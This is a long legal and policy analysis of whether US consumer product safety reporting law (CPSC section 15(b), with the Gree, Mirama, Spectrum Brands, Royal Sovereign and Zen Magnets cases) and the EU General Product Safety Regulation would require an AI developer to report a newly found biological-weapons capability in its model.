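A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section sets the maximum at $100,000 for each violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, adjusted for inflation every five years. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) raised these figures to $120,000 and $17.15 million for violations after 1 January 2022. Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) still listed these maximums in August 2026. The statute requires the next adjustment by 1 December 2026, for violations after 1 January 2027.

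Since each defective product can count as a separate violation, 143 heaters are enough to reach the cap. A court could count a language model as one product or a very large number, because millions of people may use one model that runs in a few data centres. The cap is well above the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, but below the $30 million that New York's original RAISE Act allowed for a repeat violation.

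For civil penalties, "knowingly" includes what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care, so carelessness is not a defence. A company can also be penalised for failing to report a hazard that hurt nobody. The absence of injury can reduce the penalty, because the statute lists "the occurrence or absence of injury" among the factors that affect its size, alongside the severity of the risk and the size of the business.

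Criminal liability requires a knowing and willful violation. The U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties* section allows up to five years in prison, a fine under the general federal statute on fines, or both. Directors, officers and agents can be personally liable, and the company may have to forfeit assets connected with the crime. Until Congress removed the requirement in 2008, prosecutors could bring a case only after the Commission had sent a notice of noncompliance. In one criminal case, a court fined an importer of air conditioners $8 million in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

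Some members of Congress consider the maximum civil penalties too low. Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act of 2026 Bill Text* (2026) would remove the cap on penalties for a related series of violations. A House version followed on 20 November 2026, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection, Hold Mega-Corporations Accountable* (2026).

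### Whether the capability found in May is a defect

Suppose section 15(b), or a law with the same wording, applied to the developer in the example. Whether a language model is a "consumer product" under the current Act is a separate question, and it does not matter to anyone who only wants to reuse the section's wording.

Much of section 15(b) applies easily to the example. The model has been on the market since January, the retest produced the kind of information that the Commission expects companies to evaluate, and the person who received it understood it. The lack of any known victim does not excuse a failure to report. It is harder to say whether the model "contains a defect".

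The developer's best argument is that the model is like a knife, whose sharpness makes it both useful and dangerous. People pay for a model that understands biology, and the same understanding lets it help someone make a weapon. The comparison holds if the developer cannot remove the dangerous part without ruining the useful part. The model also has not malfunctioned, and any harm would require a user who set out to commit a crime. When the Commission refers to misuse, it means misuse by consumers, and its examples mostly concern people who would be hurt by accident.

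However, the Commission excuses the danger of a knife only because the knife's usefulness outweighs the risk, and that comparison could come out differently for the model. The Commission's factors include the population exposed and the obviousness of the risk. A knife usually endangers one person at a time, while a biological weapon could kill a great many people who have never used the model. Anyone can see that a knife is sharp, but even the developer did not know about this capability until May.

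The Commission calls the kite defective even though the conductive material that makes it dangerous also makes it beautiful. Presumably a kite can give enough pleasure without that material, but a cook needs a sharp knife. A model would be more like the kite than the knife if its developer could block help with weapons while still letting it answer most biology questions, because the dangerous capability would then be separable from the model's usefulness.

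If the two are inseparable, the developer has the stronger argument about the capability itself. The Commission would have to show that a risk of unknown likelihood outweighs the capability's full usefulness to doctors, students and researchers. It could do so, given how bad the worst outcome is, but a competent lawyer could advise the developer that the information does not reasonably support the conclusion that a defect exists. The CPSC says that a company in that position "need not report".

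The argument is weaker for the safeguards. A mechanically sound power tool can still be defective if its warnings are inadequate, and by the same reasoning a model could be defective if its safeguards are inadequate for what it can do. This would also cover a developer that had known about the capability in January and wrongly judged its safeguards good enough, since the Commission recognises defects in products that are exactly as the company intended. But a warning protects someone who wants to stay safe, and a person who wants a weapon will ignore it. Child-resistant packaging on medicines is perhaps a closer comparison, since it is meant to stop someone from getting at the contents.

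However, finding a defect in the safeguards requires evidence about how well they work. If the developer's staff tested the model in May with its safeguards switched off, they learned what it can do, but not whether an ordinary customer could get it to do so. To find that out, they would have to test it again with the safeguards on. If the safeguards held, the developer might have no defect to report, even though someone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards.

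### What the unreasonable-risk trigger adds

The unreasonable-risk trigger avoids the dispute over the word "defect", because the statute requires only that the product create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The developer therefore cannot rebut it by arguing that the model worked as designed.

The CPSC's explanation of this trigger also comes close to describing a capability finding. The CPSC lists test reports, expert reports and scientific studies among the information that may show such a risk. It expects companies to report even if nobody can yet make a final determination of the risk, and not to wait for a serious injury or death. They should also report if a reasonable person "could conclude" that the risk is unreasonable. The statute uses "could" in the defect trigger but not in this one, so the CPSC's wording restores some of that allowance for doubt.

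The knife example still has some force, because deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" involves much the same weighing. The factors include the usefulness of the product, or of the feature that causes the risk, the severity of the hazard and the likelihood of serious injury. The Commission also tells companies to consider the state of the art, the availability of alternative designs and the feasibility of eliminating the risk. If an AI model gives weapons help to any customer who asks, the risk is more likely to count as unreasonable if rival developers already block such requests at little cost. It is less likely to count as unreasonable if no known safeguard works. That result is awkward, because the government would particularly want to hear about a danger that no one can remove.

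The developer's strongest remaining argument is that injury is unlikely. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do also need materials and laboratory skill. A developer could argue that the risk is therefore not unreasonable, or that the criminal creates it rather than the model. The Commission mentions foreseeable misuse when it discusses defects and substantial hazards, but not in its list of factors for unreasonable risk. That list also refers to the exposure of consumers, and the people endangered by a pathogen would mostly not be users of the product, though the statute itself does not specify whose injury or death counts.

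The developer in the example would probably have to report under this trigger if customers could get the dangerous help. The possible injury is extreme, the developer has confirmed that the help goes beyond public sources, and a reasonable person could conclude that offering it to the public creates an unreasonable risk. If strong safeguards blocked that help, the duty to report would be much less certain. A high score on a biology test would not be enough on its own to require a report, so an agency would not receive one for every model that outscores human experts. The drawback is that each developer makes the first judgement about whether its own product's risk is reasonable.

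Reporting would not expose a developer to every power the Commission has. Under section 15, the Commission can ordinarily order a recall or public notice only for a substantial product hazard, which means a defect or a broken rule. The main exception is that it can order public notice for an imminently hazardous product once it has taken that product to court. The Commission may therefore receive reports under the unreasonable-risk trigger about products it has no power to recall.

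## How section 15(b) has been enforced

Section 15(b) leaves a lot to a company's judgement, but the main court cases about it were clear-cut. In each one, a company knew that its product was failing in customers' homes and took months or years to tell the CPSC. The cases are good evidence that courts will enforce an open-ended standard, but weaker evidence about hazards found only by a company's own tests, such as the dangerous capability the developer in the example found in May.

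### The Gree dehumidifiers

Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the United States through Gree USA, a Californian joint venture. The compressors could overheat, and the plastic did not meet the fire-resistance standard that the companies claimed for it. The companies admitted the following events in Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021):

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 July 2012 | Gree USA's chief executive sees a video of a burning dehumidifier. He sends it to Gree's Hong Kong subsidiary as urgent, and calls it the third reported fire in a Gree appliance since about June. |
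| 4 September 2012 | He writes that dehumidifiers from Gree USA's own warehouse burned in a test. |
| 10 September 2012 | He tells the head of the parent company that headquarters has instructed him not to report, and warns that withholding such information can lead to prosecution. |
| 19 September 2012 | At a recorded meeting, a manager from the Hong Kong subsidiary describes both defects and at least five customer reports of fires. He wants to delay any recall for six to nine months, because cooler weather should mean fewer fires. |
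| November 2012 | An independent laboratory confirms the overheating. A lawyer advises the chief executive to report the fires immediately. |
| January 2013 | The insurance company also suggests a report and a recall. |
| 14 March 2013 | The companies first report to the CPSC. They mention fires and property damage, but not the defects. |
| 12 September 2013 | Gree and the CPSC announce a recall of 2.2 million dehumidifiers. |

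The companies accepted that they had reportable information by 19 September 2012, but they took almost six months to file a report that was due within 24 hours. Their statement describes several fires before 19 September but no injuries, so Gree is the closest of these cases to a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. Prosecutors later linked the dehumidifiers to four deaths or serious injuries.

Some of what the companies knew came from testing. The parent company's engineers could not reproduce the reported fire, but they found both defects while trying. The Hong Kong manager then urged Gree USA not to commission an outside test, because it would show that the plastic was substandard. An AI developer could likewise avoid outside evaluations because of what they would reveal. If a duty depends only on what a company knows, the company can avoid it by not investigating. The CPSC's rule on diligent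 investigation reduces this problem.

The Gree companies agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million without admitting the charges, according to CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016). The charges also covered false statements to CPSC staff and misuse of a safety certification mark. Three Gree companies later reached a criminal settlement worth $91 million in total, including restitution to victims and a $500,000 fine for Gree USA, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

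In November 2023 a jury also convicted Gree USA's chief executive, Charley Loh, and its chief administrative officer, Simon Chu, of conspiracy and failure to report. Prosecutors had unusually direct evidence. According to Foley & Lardner (2023), they could use an admission, given in answer to a judge's question, that an executive had believed in September 2012 that there should be a recall. In June 2025 the court sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. Both men appealed (Cooley, *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report*, 2025).

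Loh's lawyer objected that the parent company had pressed for the delay, yet only the American executives went to prison. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). A US reporting duty for AI would be similarly hard to enforce against people who suppressed a finding while working abroad.

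### A possible defect is enough

Mirama Enterprises, a Californian company that traded as Aroma Housewares, distributed between 30,000 and 40,000 juice extractors, and 23 customers complained that theirs had failed. Some said their juicers had exploded and thrown plastic and razor-sharp metal as far as eight feet. One woman spent a night in hospital and suffered permanent damage to her fingers, hand and arm. The company tested some juicers but could not reproduce the failure, and it never found the cause. It did not report the problem to the CPSC, but some of the customers did. When the agency asked, the company disclosed the complaints and its test results, and a recall followed a few months later.

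In *U.S. v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc* (2002), a federal judge in the Southern District of California ruled against the company without a full trial. On appeal the company contested only the penalty, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide in *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc* (2004) whether 23 complaints about its juicers were enough to require a report. But the court rejected the company's argument that the government had to prove the juicers were actually defective. It held that information about a possible defect triggers the duty to report, and that the report then allows the Commission to decide whether a defect exists.

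The company also argued that it had failed to report at most 23 juicers, one for each complaint. The court counted every juicer on the market, because the ones that had exploded mattered only as evidence about the rest. It reasoned that the company's reading would give firms no incentive to report dangers they discovered through their own tests. This reasoning would help a regulator in the May example, where the developer has a test result and no complaints. The court upheld a penalty of $300,000, a fifth of the maximum at the time.

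The company had to report even though its tests did not reproduce the problem. An AI developer may likewise fail to reproduce an outside researcher's result, perhaps because it lacks the researcher's prompts or tools. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the developer could not treat that failure as proof that there was nothing to report. However, 23 similar complaints are much stronger evidence than one unconfirmed claim about a model.

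### A duty that lasts until the company reports

A subsidiary of Spectrum Brands sold coffee makers with carafe handles that could break off, causing burns. It had received about 60 complaints by May 2009 and around 1,600 by the time it reported in 2012, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2019). The Justice Department says the report came in April 2012, after a customer's class action had alleged that the carafes were defectively designed. Spectrum recalled the coffee makers but then distributed over 600 more carafes.

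The government sued in 2015, and the Western District of Wisconsin found in *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016) that the company had reported years late. Claims for such penalties expire after five years, and Spectrum argued on appeal that the time to sue had run out in 2014 because its duty to report had arisen in 2009.

The Seventh Circuit disagreed in May 2019, holding that the violation continued until Spectrum reported in 2012 and that the five-year limitations period began only then, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Recall Roundup*. The court upheld an $821,000 penalty for late reporting. It also upheld a permanent injunction that required Spectrum to hire an outside expert, according to Justia's *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2019).

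If the limitation period had started when the duty to report arose, a company could have escaped the penalty by staying silent for five years. Under the Seventh Circuit's rule, a developer that found a dangerous capability and told nobody would still be in violation years later, even if it had learned nothing more.

### A report that leaves out most of the facts

Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, spoke to the CPSC about its hazard but allegedly misled the agency. Between 2008 and 2014 it sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a drain motor that could reportedly short-circuit and start a fire. According to court filings that Mondaq describes, the company told the CPSC in November 2010 that it knew of only two fires and had stopped selling the product, when it allegedly knew of at least 16 and was still selling it. In August 2016 a woman died from smoke inhalation after her air conditioner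 caught fire, and her two children were injured. The company did not recall the models until 2021.

Royal Sovereign agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million, then pleaded guilty in August 2025 to willfully failing to report. Its April 2026 sentence included a criminal fine and $395,786 in restitution. Mondaq attributes the criminal charges to a misstatement about the number of fires. A comparable report from an AI developer might include a reassuring test result from January but omit an alarming one from May.

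Other recent penalties were similar in size. In fiscal year 2023, BJ's Wholesale Club, Generac, Peloton and Whirlpool each agreed to pay between $9 million and $19 million, according to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report*.

### Hazards that no customer has noticed

Mirama's customers complained to the Commission, Spectrum faced a class action, and Gree and Royal Sovereign knew about fires in people's homes. None of these companies was punished for failing to report a hazard known only from its own tests. The law also covers that failure, but it is harder to detect.

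When a company issues a recall or the CPSC investigates a product, the agency almost always checks whether the company reported on time, according to *CPSC Reporting Requirement Penalties Continue*, a note by the law firm Paley Rothman. That works well for products that visibly break. But if an AI developer withheld its May finding, there would be no damaged product to prompt an investigation. An agency would probably learn of the finding only from an employee, from an outside researcher who found the same thing, or by inspecting the developer's test records.

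A product change may also suggest that a company knew of a hazard it hadn't reported. Kenneth Ross, the product-safety lawyer who wrote the In Compliance Magazine article, reviewed penalty cases from before 2021 and found some in which the manufacturer had changed a design for safety reasons without reporting the problem to the CPSC. According to the agency, Gree had done this too. If the developer suddenly tightened its filters on biology questions in late May, an agency could ask why. It would have to ask carefully, because a developer that expects every new safeguard to bring an investigation may be slower to add one.

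### Zen Magnets and the product that works as designed

Zen Magnets, a small company in Colorado, sold a product that worked as intended, unlike the dehumidifiers, juicers, carafes and air conditioners, which all malfunctioned. Nobody accused the company of reporting late. Its dispute with the Commission was about whether the agency could order a recall, and the answer depended on the meaning of "defect", which is also the hardest word to apply to an AI model.

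The company sold sets of small, very strong magnetic balls for building shapes. If a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and cause blockages or holes. The magnets' strength made them both enjoyable and dangerous, and the injuries came from misuse.

In August 2012 the Commission's staff filed an administrative complaint seeking a recall. An administrative law judge ruled mostly for the company in March 2016, finding that the magnets were not defective when sold with proper warnings and age restrictions. The Commission overruled him in October 2017 and ordered a recall, reasoning that misuse by children was foreseeable and that warnings could not adequately prevent it.

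The company challenged the order in federal court. In June 2018 a district judge in Colorado set it aside because earlier remarks by Commissioner Robert Adler suggested that he had prejudged the case. The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2020, finding that Adler's participation had not denied the company due process. The recall came in August 2021, nine years after the complaint.

The Commission had also issued a general safety standard in 2014 to restrict such magnets. Zen Magnets challenged the standard separately, and the Tenth Circuit struck it down in 2016 because the Commission's factual findings were incomplete and inadequately explained. The Commission issued a new standard in 2022.

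The Commission's decision supports the argument that a model can be defective even if it works as designed, when misuse is foreseeable and warnings do not prevent it. But as in the Commission's other examples of misuse, the children who were hurt meant no harm, and a magnetic toy is much less useful than a model that is capable in biology.

The administrative judge and the Commission also reached opposite conclusions about the same product after years of argument. A company's engineers could hardly settle such a question in 10 working days, but they do not have to, because a question on which experts seriously disagree may well meet the "reasonably supports" standard. Still, a company that honestly agreed with the judge would have had a reasonable case for not reporting.

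### The complaint that the standard is too vague

Companies have good reason to find this standard hard to follow. The factors for deciding whether a product is defective have no fixed weights, and the Commission usually judges whether a company should have reported once the product has already failed, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand. After *Mirama*, a company may owe a penalty for failing to report a product that turns out not to be defective.

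Settlements do not always clarify the standard. Joseph Mohorovic, a Republican commissioner, voted for the Gree penalty but complained that the public agreement revealed too little. In *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* (2016), he called the size of the penalty "virtually meaningless" by itself. The agreement did not explain why Gree deserved the maximum when other late reporters had paid less, so other companies could not learn what to avoid.

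The Commission responds by advising companies to report when in doubt. According to its handbook, reproduced in Justia's *Statutory Requirements*, Congress made the duty broad because it wanted widespread reporting of potential hazards, including risks that the agency could reduce through labels, education or new standards. The handbook adds that companies often learn of safety problems long before the Commission does. A precise list of reportable faults would omit the ones that nobody had thought of. This argument is at least as strong for AI models, whose abilities can surprise their developers.

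Ross agrees that reporting is the prudent choice, but he thinks it carries risk. He writes that the CPSC has become very aggressive in seeking recalls, even where a recall is arguably unwarranted. If a company refuses, the agency can issue a public warning about its product. A company can therefore follow the advice "when in doubt, report" more easily if it trusts the agency to react proportionately.

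Assessing the system also requires knowing how many reports arrive each year and what share lead to recalls. According to Ross, the CPSC states that a significant percentage of reports do not result in a recall, but he gives no figure. If nearly every report led to a recall, companies would probably be holding back doubtful cases, while if hardly any did, staff might be spending most of their time on reports that companies filed only to protect themselves. An AI agency could publish both numbers without revealing anything about a particular model.

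The Commission has also tried a more precise alternative. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) describes a "working model" with objective reporting criteria, which companies could join voluntarily in return for protection from civil penalties. For AI, an agency could publish a list of specific test results that developers must always report, and promise not to penalise those who do so on time. The general duty would still have to cover unexpected capabilities, or developers would treat the list as the limit of what they had to disclose.

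### The state of the Commission in 2025 and 2026

Even a well-drafted reporting duty needs an agency that can read the reports and act on them, and the CPSC's leadership has been in dispute since May 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court sided with the president in July. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could also dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Fourth Circuit relied on that decision when it upheld the CPSC removals on 22 September, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026).

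The Commission ordinarily needs three members to conduct official business, but two are enough for up to six months (Mondaq, *No Quorum No More?*, 2026). In August 2025 the two remaining commissioners, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak, delegated nearly all of the agency's powers to its chairman. Dziak then resigned, and Feldman, the acting chairman, ran the agency alone for about a year. No court had ruled on whether the delegation was lawful when Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* appeared.

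Two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, restored the quorum on 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The quorum may not last, because Feldman's term ends in October 2026. He can stay for up to another year, but if he leaves and isn't replaced, only two members will remain.

The agency has also shrunk. It had about 545 employees in fiscal year 2024, and its 2026 budget request provided for 459, according to the same Mondaq guide. The request was for $135 million, about 10% less than the previous year's funding. The administration has proposed moving the Commission's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, but only Congress can authorise that.

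The agency denies that it has become less effective. Its spokesman called the past two years the most successful in its history (Scripps News, *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*). Lorenze, then the agency's executive director, said at his June 2026 confirmation hearing that average monthly recalls had risen by 73% and warnings issued without a company's agreement by 159% (Mondaq, *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations*, 2026). These figures are evidence of an active agency, but they do not measure how carefully its staff read companies' reports, since recalls can also start with port inspections or customer complaints.

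At the Gree sentencing, a Justice Department lawyer argued that the government could not realistically police every company because the CPSC is so small, and that long prison sentences were needed as a deterrent. An agency that received reports of dangerous AI capabilities would be similarly short of staff and would also need rarer skills. An electrical engineer can assess a report about an overheating heater, but assessing the finding from May would require people who understand both biological weapons and AI model testing, and who could judge quickly whether other developers' models posed the same danger.

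## The EU General Product Safety Regulation

Under US law, the hardest question about the finding in May is whether a model that works as intended can have a defect. That question does not arise under European Union law, which requires companies to report unsafe consumer products whether or not they have a defect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers most consumer products apart from food, medicines and a few other categories, and each member state's own authorities enforce it. It contains two reporting duties, one for dangerous products and one for accidents.

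### Two separate duties

Article 9(8) applies when a manufacturer "considers or has reason to believe" that a product it has put on the market is dangerous. The manufacturer must immediately correct the problem, if necessary by withdrawing or recalling the product. It must also warn consumers and inform the authorities.

Article 20 applies only after harm. If a product causes an accident, the manufacturer must notify the authorities in the country where it happened. An accident here means an occurrence associated with a product's use that results in death or serious adverse effects on a person's health and safety. Those effects can be temporary and include illnesses as well as injuries.

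| | Article 9(8): dangerous products | Article 20: accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A product on the market is dangerous | A product has caused a death or serious adverse effects on someone's health and safety |
| Knowledge standard | The manufacturer considers the product dangerous, or has reason to believe so from information in its possession | The manufacturer knows about the accident |
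| Deadline | Immediately | Without undue delay after learning of the accident |
| Recipient | Consumers, and the authorities of every member state where the product has been available | The authorities of the member state where the accident happened |
| Contents | The risk, any corrective measures so far and, if available, the number of products still on the market in each country | The product's type and identification number, and the circumstances if known |

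Like the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, Article 20 requires harm, so it would not cover the finding in May. But the Regulation also has a separate reporting duty that does not require harm. A legislature that already has a harm-based incident law for AI could copy this design by adding a second duty to report capability findings, without changing its definition of an incident.

Article 9(8) has the lower knowledge standard, which makes sense because whether a product is dangerous is more often a matter of judgement than whether an accident happened. A company cannot avoid the duty by declining to reach a conclusion if its own files give it reason to believe that the product is dangerous. The directive that the Regulation replaced was worded slightly differently. According to the European Commission's manual for the older reporting system, *Product Safety Business Alert Gateway*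 (2018), companies had to report if they "know or ought to know" of a danger, judged as professionals and on the information they had. The new wording probably leads to much the same result in most cases.

Both versions depend on information the company already has, so neither would clearly have required the developer to retest its model in May. If an outside researcher had written to the developer in March, however, the developer would have had the letter. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to investigate complaints that a product is dangerous, although this requirement seems meant mainly for complaints from consumers.

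The word "immediately" in Article 9(8) is stricter than the CPSC's timetable but vaguer. The article sets no number of days, so a developer with a surprising test result would have to judge when repeating the test counts as delaying the report.

A manufacturer that has fixed a product's safety problem must still tell the authorities, because the Regulation joins the duties to correct, warn and inform with "and". This matters for AI because a developer can often change a model's safeguards within hours without any customer noticing.

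Importers and distributors have similar reporting duties to manufacturers', and online marketplaces must report dangerous products that they actually know about. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can legally become its manufacturer if the change creates or increases a hazard that the original risk assessment did not foresee. A business that connected the new tool to the model and sold the combination to consumers might therefore have to report it. If consumers connected the tool themselves, the original developer would still be the only manufacturer.

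### What makes a product dangerous

The Regulation defines a dangerous product as any product that is not a "safe product". Article 3 defines a safe product as one that, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, presents either no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety.

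The Regulation treats any product that is not safe as dangerous, so "dangerous" covers more than it does in ordinary speech. A manufacturer must report a dangerous product even if it does not pose a "serious risk", which the Regulation defines as one that requires rapid intervention by the authorities. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a very unlikely harm can make a product dangerous if it would be severe enough.

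Article 6 lists what companies and authorities must take into account when they assess safety:

- the product's characteristics, such as its design, composition and instructions
- how it affects other products that people will foreseeably use with it, and how those products affect it
- its labels, warnings and other information
- the consumers who use it, especially children, older people and people with disabilities
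- an appearance that could lead people to misuse it, as when a product looks like food
- the cybersecurity features it needs against outside influences, including "malicious third parties", that could affect its safety
- its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", if it has any.

The entry on other products fits the example better than the last entry, even though the last one looks as if it was written for AI. The model became more capable between January and May because somebody could now connect it to a new tool, not because it had learned anything. Article 6 expressly includes separate items "meant to determine, change or complete" the way a product works. If it was reasonably foreseeable that people would use such a tool with the model, the developer has to assess the two together.

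Article 6 also provides that a product is not dangerous merely because a higher level of safety is feasible or because less risky products exist. The CPSC, by contrast, tells companies to consider alternative designs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. A European authority could not call the model dangerous solely because rival developers had better filters. However, it could consider the state of the art, which Article 8 lists as a further factor, so rivals' practice would still be relevant.

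The Regulation covers mental as well as physical harm. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. In its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the European Commission tells businesses that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep, or endanger consumers' cognitive abilities. According to the law firm Cooley's note *EU's General Product Safety Regulation* (2024), a company that discovers a mental-health risk may have to report it to the authorities.

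### From a company's report to a European alert

Companies file both kinds of report through a web portal, the Safety Business Gateway. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) give the example of a manufacturer that discovers its folding chair could collapse under the user's weight. Although the example mentions no accident, the company must correct the problem, inform consumers and file a report.

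Suppose the company has sold the chair in France and Italy. It logs in to the Gateway and selects both countries. On the form, it identifies the product, describes the risk and gives information about the supply chain. It must also state what corrective measures it has taken and, if it knows, how many chairs remain on the market in each country. It can attach its own risk assessment, but the authorities may assess the risk differently.

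The French and Italian authorities see the report immediately and analyse it. If they find that the chair is dangerous, they take appropriate measures, and what follows depends on how serious the risk is:

- Serious risk: the authority must send an alert through a separate network, the Safety Gate Rapid Alert System, within four working days of a corrective measure. The European Commission then has four working days to check the alert and, if it is complete, pass it to the other member states. Those countries must report any measures they take in turn.
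- Less serious risk: the authority must inform the European Commission but can choose whether to do so through the alert system.

At this stage, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) does use the word "defect", requiring an authority's alert to explain "the defect of the product and how it leads to the risk". This requirement applies to alerts between authorities and does not narrow the manufacturer's duty. But an official preparing an alert about the finding in May would have to describe it in terms much better suited to a physical product such as a folding chair.

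The older system's form had seven sections. The manual advised companies to send the first five as soon as possible and to add details of other firms holding the product later. An AI agency could likewise collect the test result and the state of the safeguards first, and a list of the businesses that use the model later.

A company can see only its own reports in the Gateway, and each national authority can see only those sent to its country. However, the European Commission publishes selected information from validated alerts, and the Regulation gives the public access to the product's identity, the nature of the risk and the measures taken. A manufacturer must also keep other companies in its supply chain informed of safety issues it identifies. In the example, those companies could include businesses that build products on the model, but not a rival developer whose model might have the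 same capability.

National authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, the most since the system began in 2003, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). That was 13% more than the 4,137 that European Consumer Centre Spain gives for 2024. Authorities also recorded 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025, such as recalls and orders to remove online listings.

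These figures count authorities' alerts, which can begin with a consumer's complaint or an inspection, so they do not measure how often companies report dangers before an injury. They also include risks to the environment and property. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts in 2025. Almost eight in 10 of those, or more than a quarter of all alerts, concerned a single fragrance chemical that the EU had already banned. An authority can identify such a product with a laboratory test, so the totals are weak evidence that the open-ended definition of a safe product works well in difficult cases.

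### Whether the Regulation covers a chatbot

The Regulation defines a product as "any item" that is intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. In its guidelines for businesses, the European Commission interprets this to include intangible items such as apps and software, and names chatbots as an example. The Regulation excludes services but covers products that a company supplies as part of a service. It therefore probably covers a developer that offers its model to the EU public through a chatbot. A developer that sells access only to other businesses has a better argument that it supplies no consumer product.

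Most of the manufacturer's duties in the Regulation do not apply to a product that already faces specific requirements under EU harmonisation legislation, which sets common conditions for selling a type of product across the EU. The duties that no longer apply include the Article 9 duty to report a danger, so the manufacturer must report one before any accident only if the harmonisation legislation requires it. The Article 20 duty to report accidents still applies.

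It is uncertain how this rule applies to a capable AI model. The European Commission expects the Regulation to cover the safety risks of "low-risk" AI products. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the Regulation as a safety net for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk under that Act. A general chatbot may well belong in that group, since the high-risk category depends largely on a system's purpose rather than its capability.

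However, the AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including the notice about high-impact capabilities. The developer could argue that these are specific requirements, so Article 9 does not apply to its model. An authority could reply that the consumer product is the chatbot, which is not high-risk, and that the safety net exists for such products. The authority's reading fits Recital 166 better. If the developer's reading prevailed, the Regulation's early-reporting duty would cover simple chatbots but not the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

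### The finding in May and the problem of criminal use

If Article 9 does apply, the main question is whether the chatbot is dangerous.

Some findings would raise little doubt. One example would be a May test result showing that the chatbot sometimes tells people to mix two household cleaners that together give off a toxic gas. Even if nobody had followed the advice, asking a chatbot about cleaning is plainly a foreseeable use, and the case would be close to that of the folding chair. The developer would also have to take seriously a finding that hackers could secretly change the chatbot's answers to medical questions, because Article 6 covers outside attacks that make a product unsafe.

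Help with a biological weapon is different because the user intends to commit a crime. Such help makes the chatbot dangerous only if this use falls within "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use".

An authority could reasonably argue that foreseeable use includes asking a model to help make a weapon. The Regulation's definition does not limit foreseeable use to lawful use, and a developer that tests whether its model can give such help has evidently foreseen that somebody might ask for it. Article 2 also requires authorities to apply the Regulation with due regard for the precautionary principle, under which doubts about a product's effect on human health justify precautions.

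The rest of the Regulation suggests that it does not cover users who deliberately turn a product against others. Article 6 mentions malicious people only as outsiders who interfere with the product, and the recitals likewise mention "hacking the product". The legislators had therefore considered people with bad intentions, but they did not list such users. The kinds of misuse in Article 6 are mistakes, such as a child putting soap that looks like a cake in their mouth. The Regulation's standard for a product is also consumers' health and safety, but most of the people a pathogen would endanger might never have used the chatbot.

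Even if criminal use counted, not every kitchen knife would be a dangerous product, because a safe product may present the minimum risks compatible with its use, and a useful knife has to be sharp. A chatbot could fail the same test if its help with weapons could be separated from its usefulness, as the conductive material could be in the CPSC's kite example. The authority would still have to explain why it was not relying only on the feasibility of a safer product, which Article 6 forbids.

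A developer could probably defend a decision not to report the finding in May under Article 9(8). The text does not rule out the authority's argument, and the US CPSC has already treated children's foreseeable misuse of magnets as relevant to whether the magnets were defective. But a child who swallows a magnet is quite different from an adult who plans an attack. A drafter who wanted to cover capability findings should therefore expressly mention deliberate misuse by users and protect the public as well as consumers.

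Article 9(8) would also suit such a report poorly, because the manufacturer must inform consumers as well as the authorities. A written recall notice must describe the hazard clearly and must not play it down by stating that no accidents have been reported. These requirements are sensible for the folding chair, but publicity about the May finding could help an attacker, as it could under the CPSC's rules.

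### How companies can apply such an open test

Companies might reasonably object that they cannot tell which risks are "minimum" and "acceptable". A member state may fine a manufacturer that guesses wrongly, but a manufacturer that reports every doubt may recall safe products.

The Regulation relies heavily on technical standards to reduce this uncertainty. If a product meets a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it is safe with respect to the risks the standard covers. If there is no such standard, meeting national safety requirements can have the same effect. For other risks, Article 8 directs companies to sources such as international standards, industry codes, scientific opinion and consumers' reasonable expectations.

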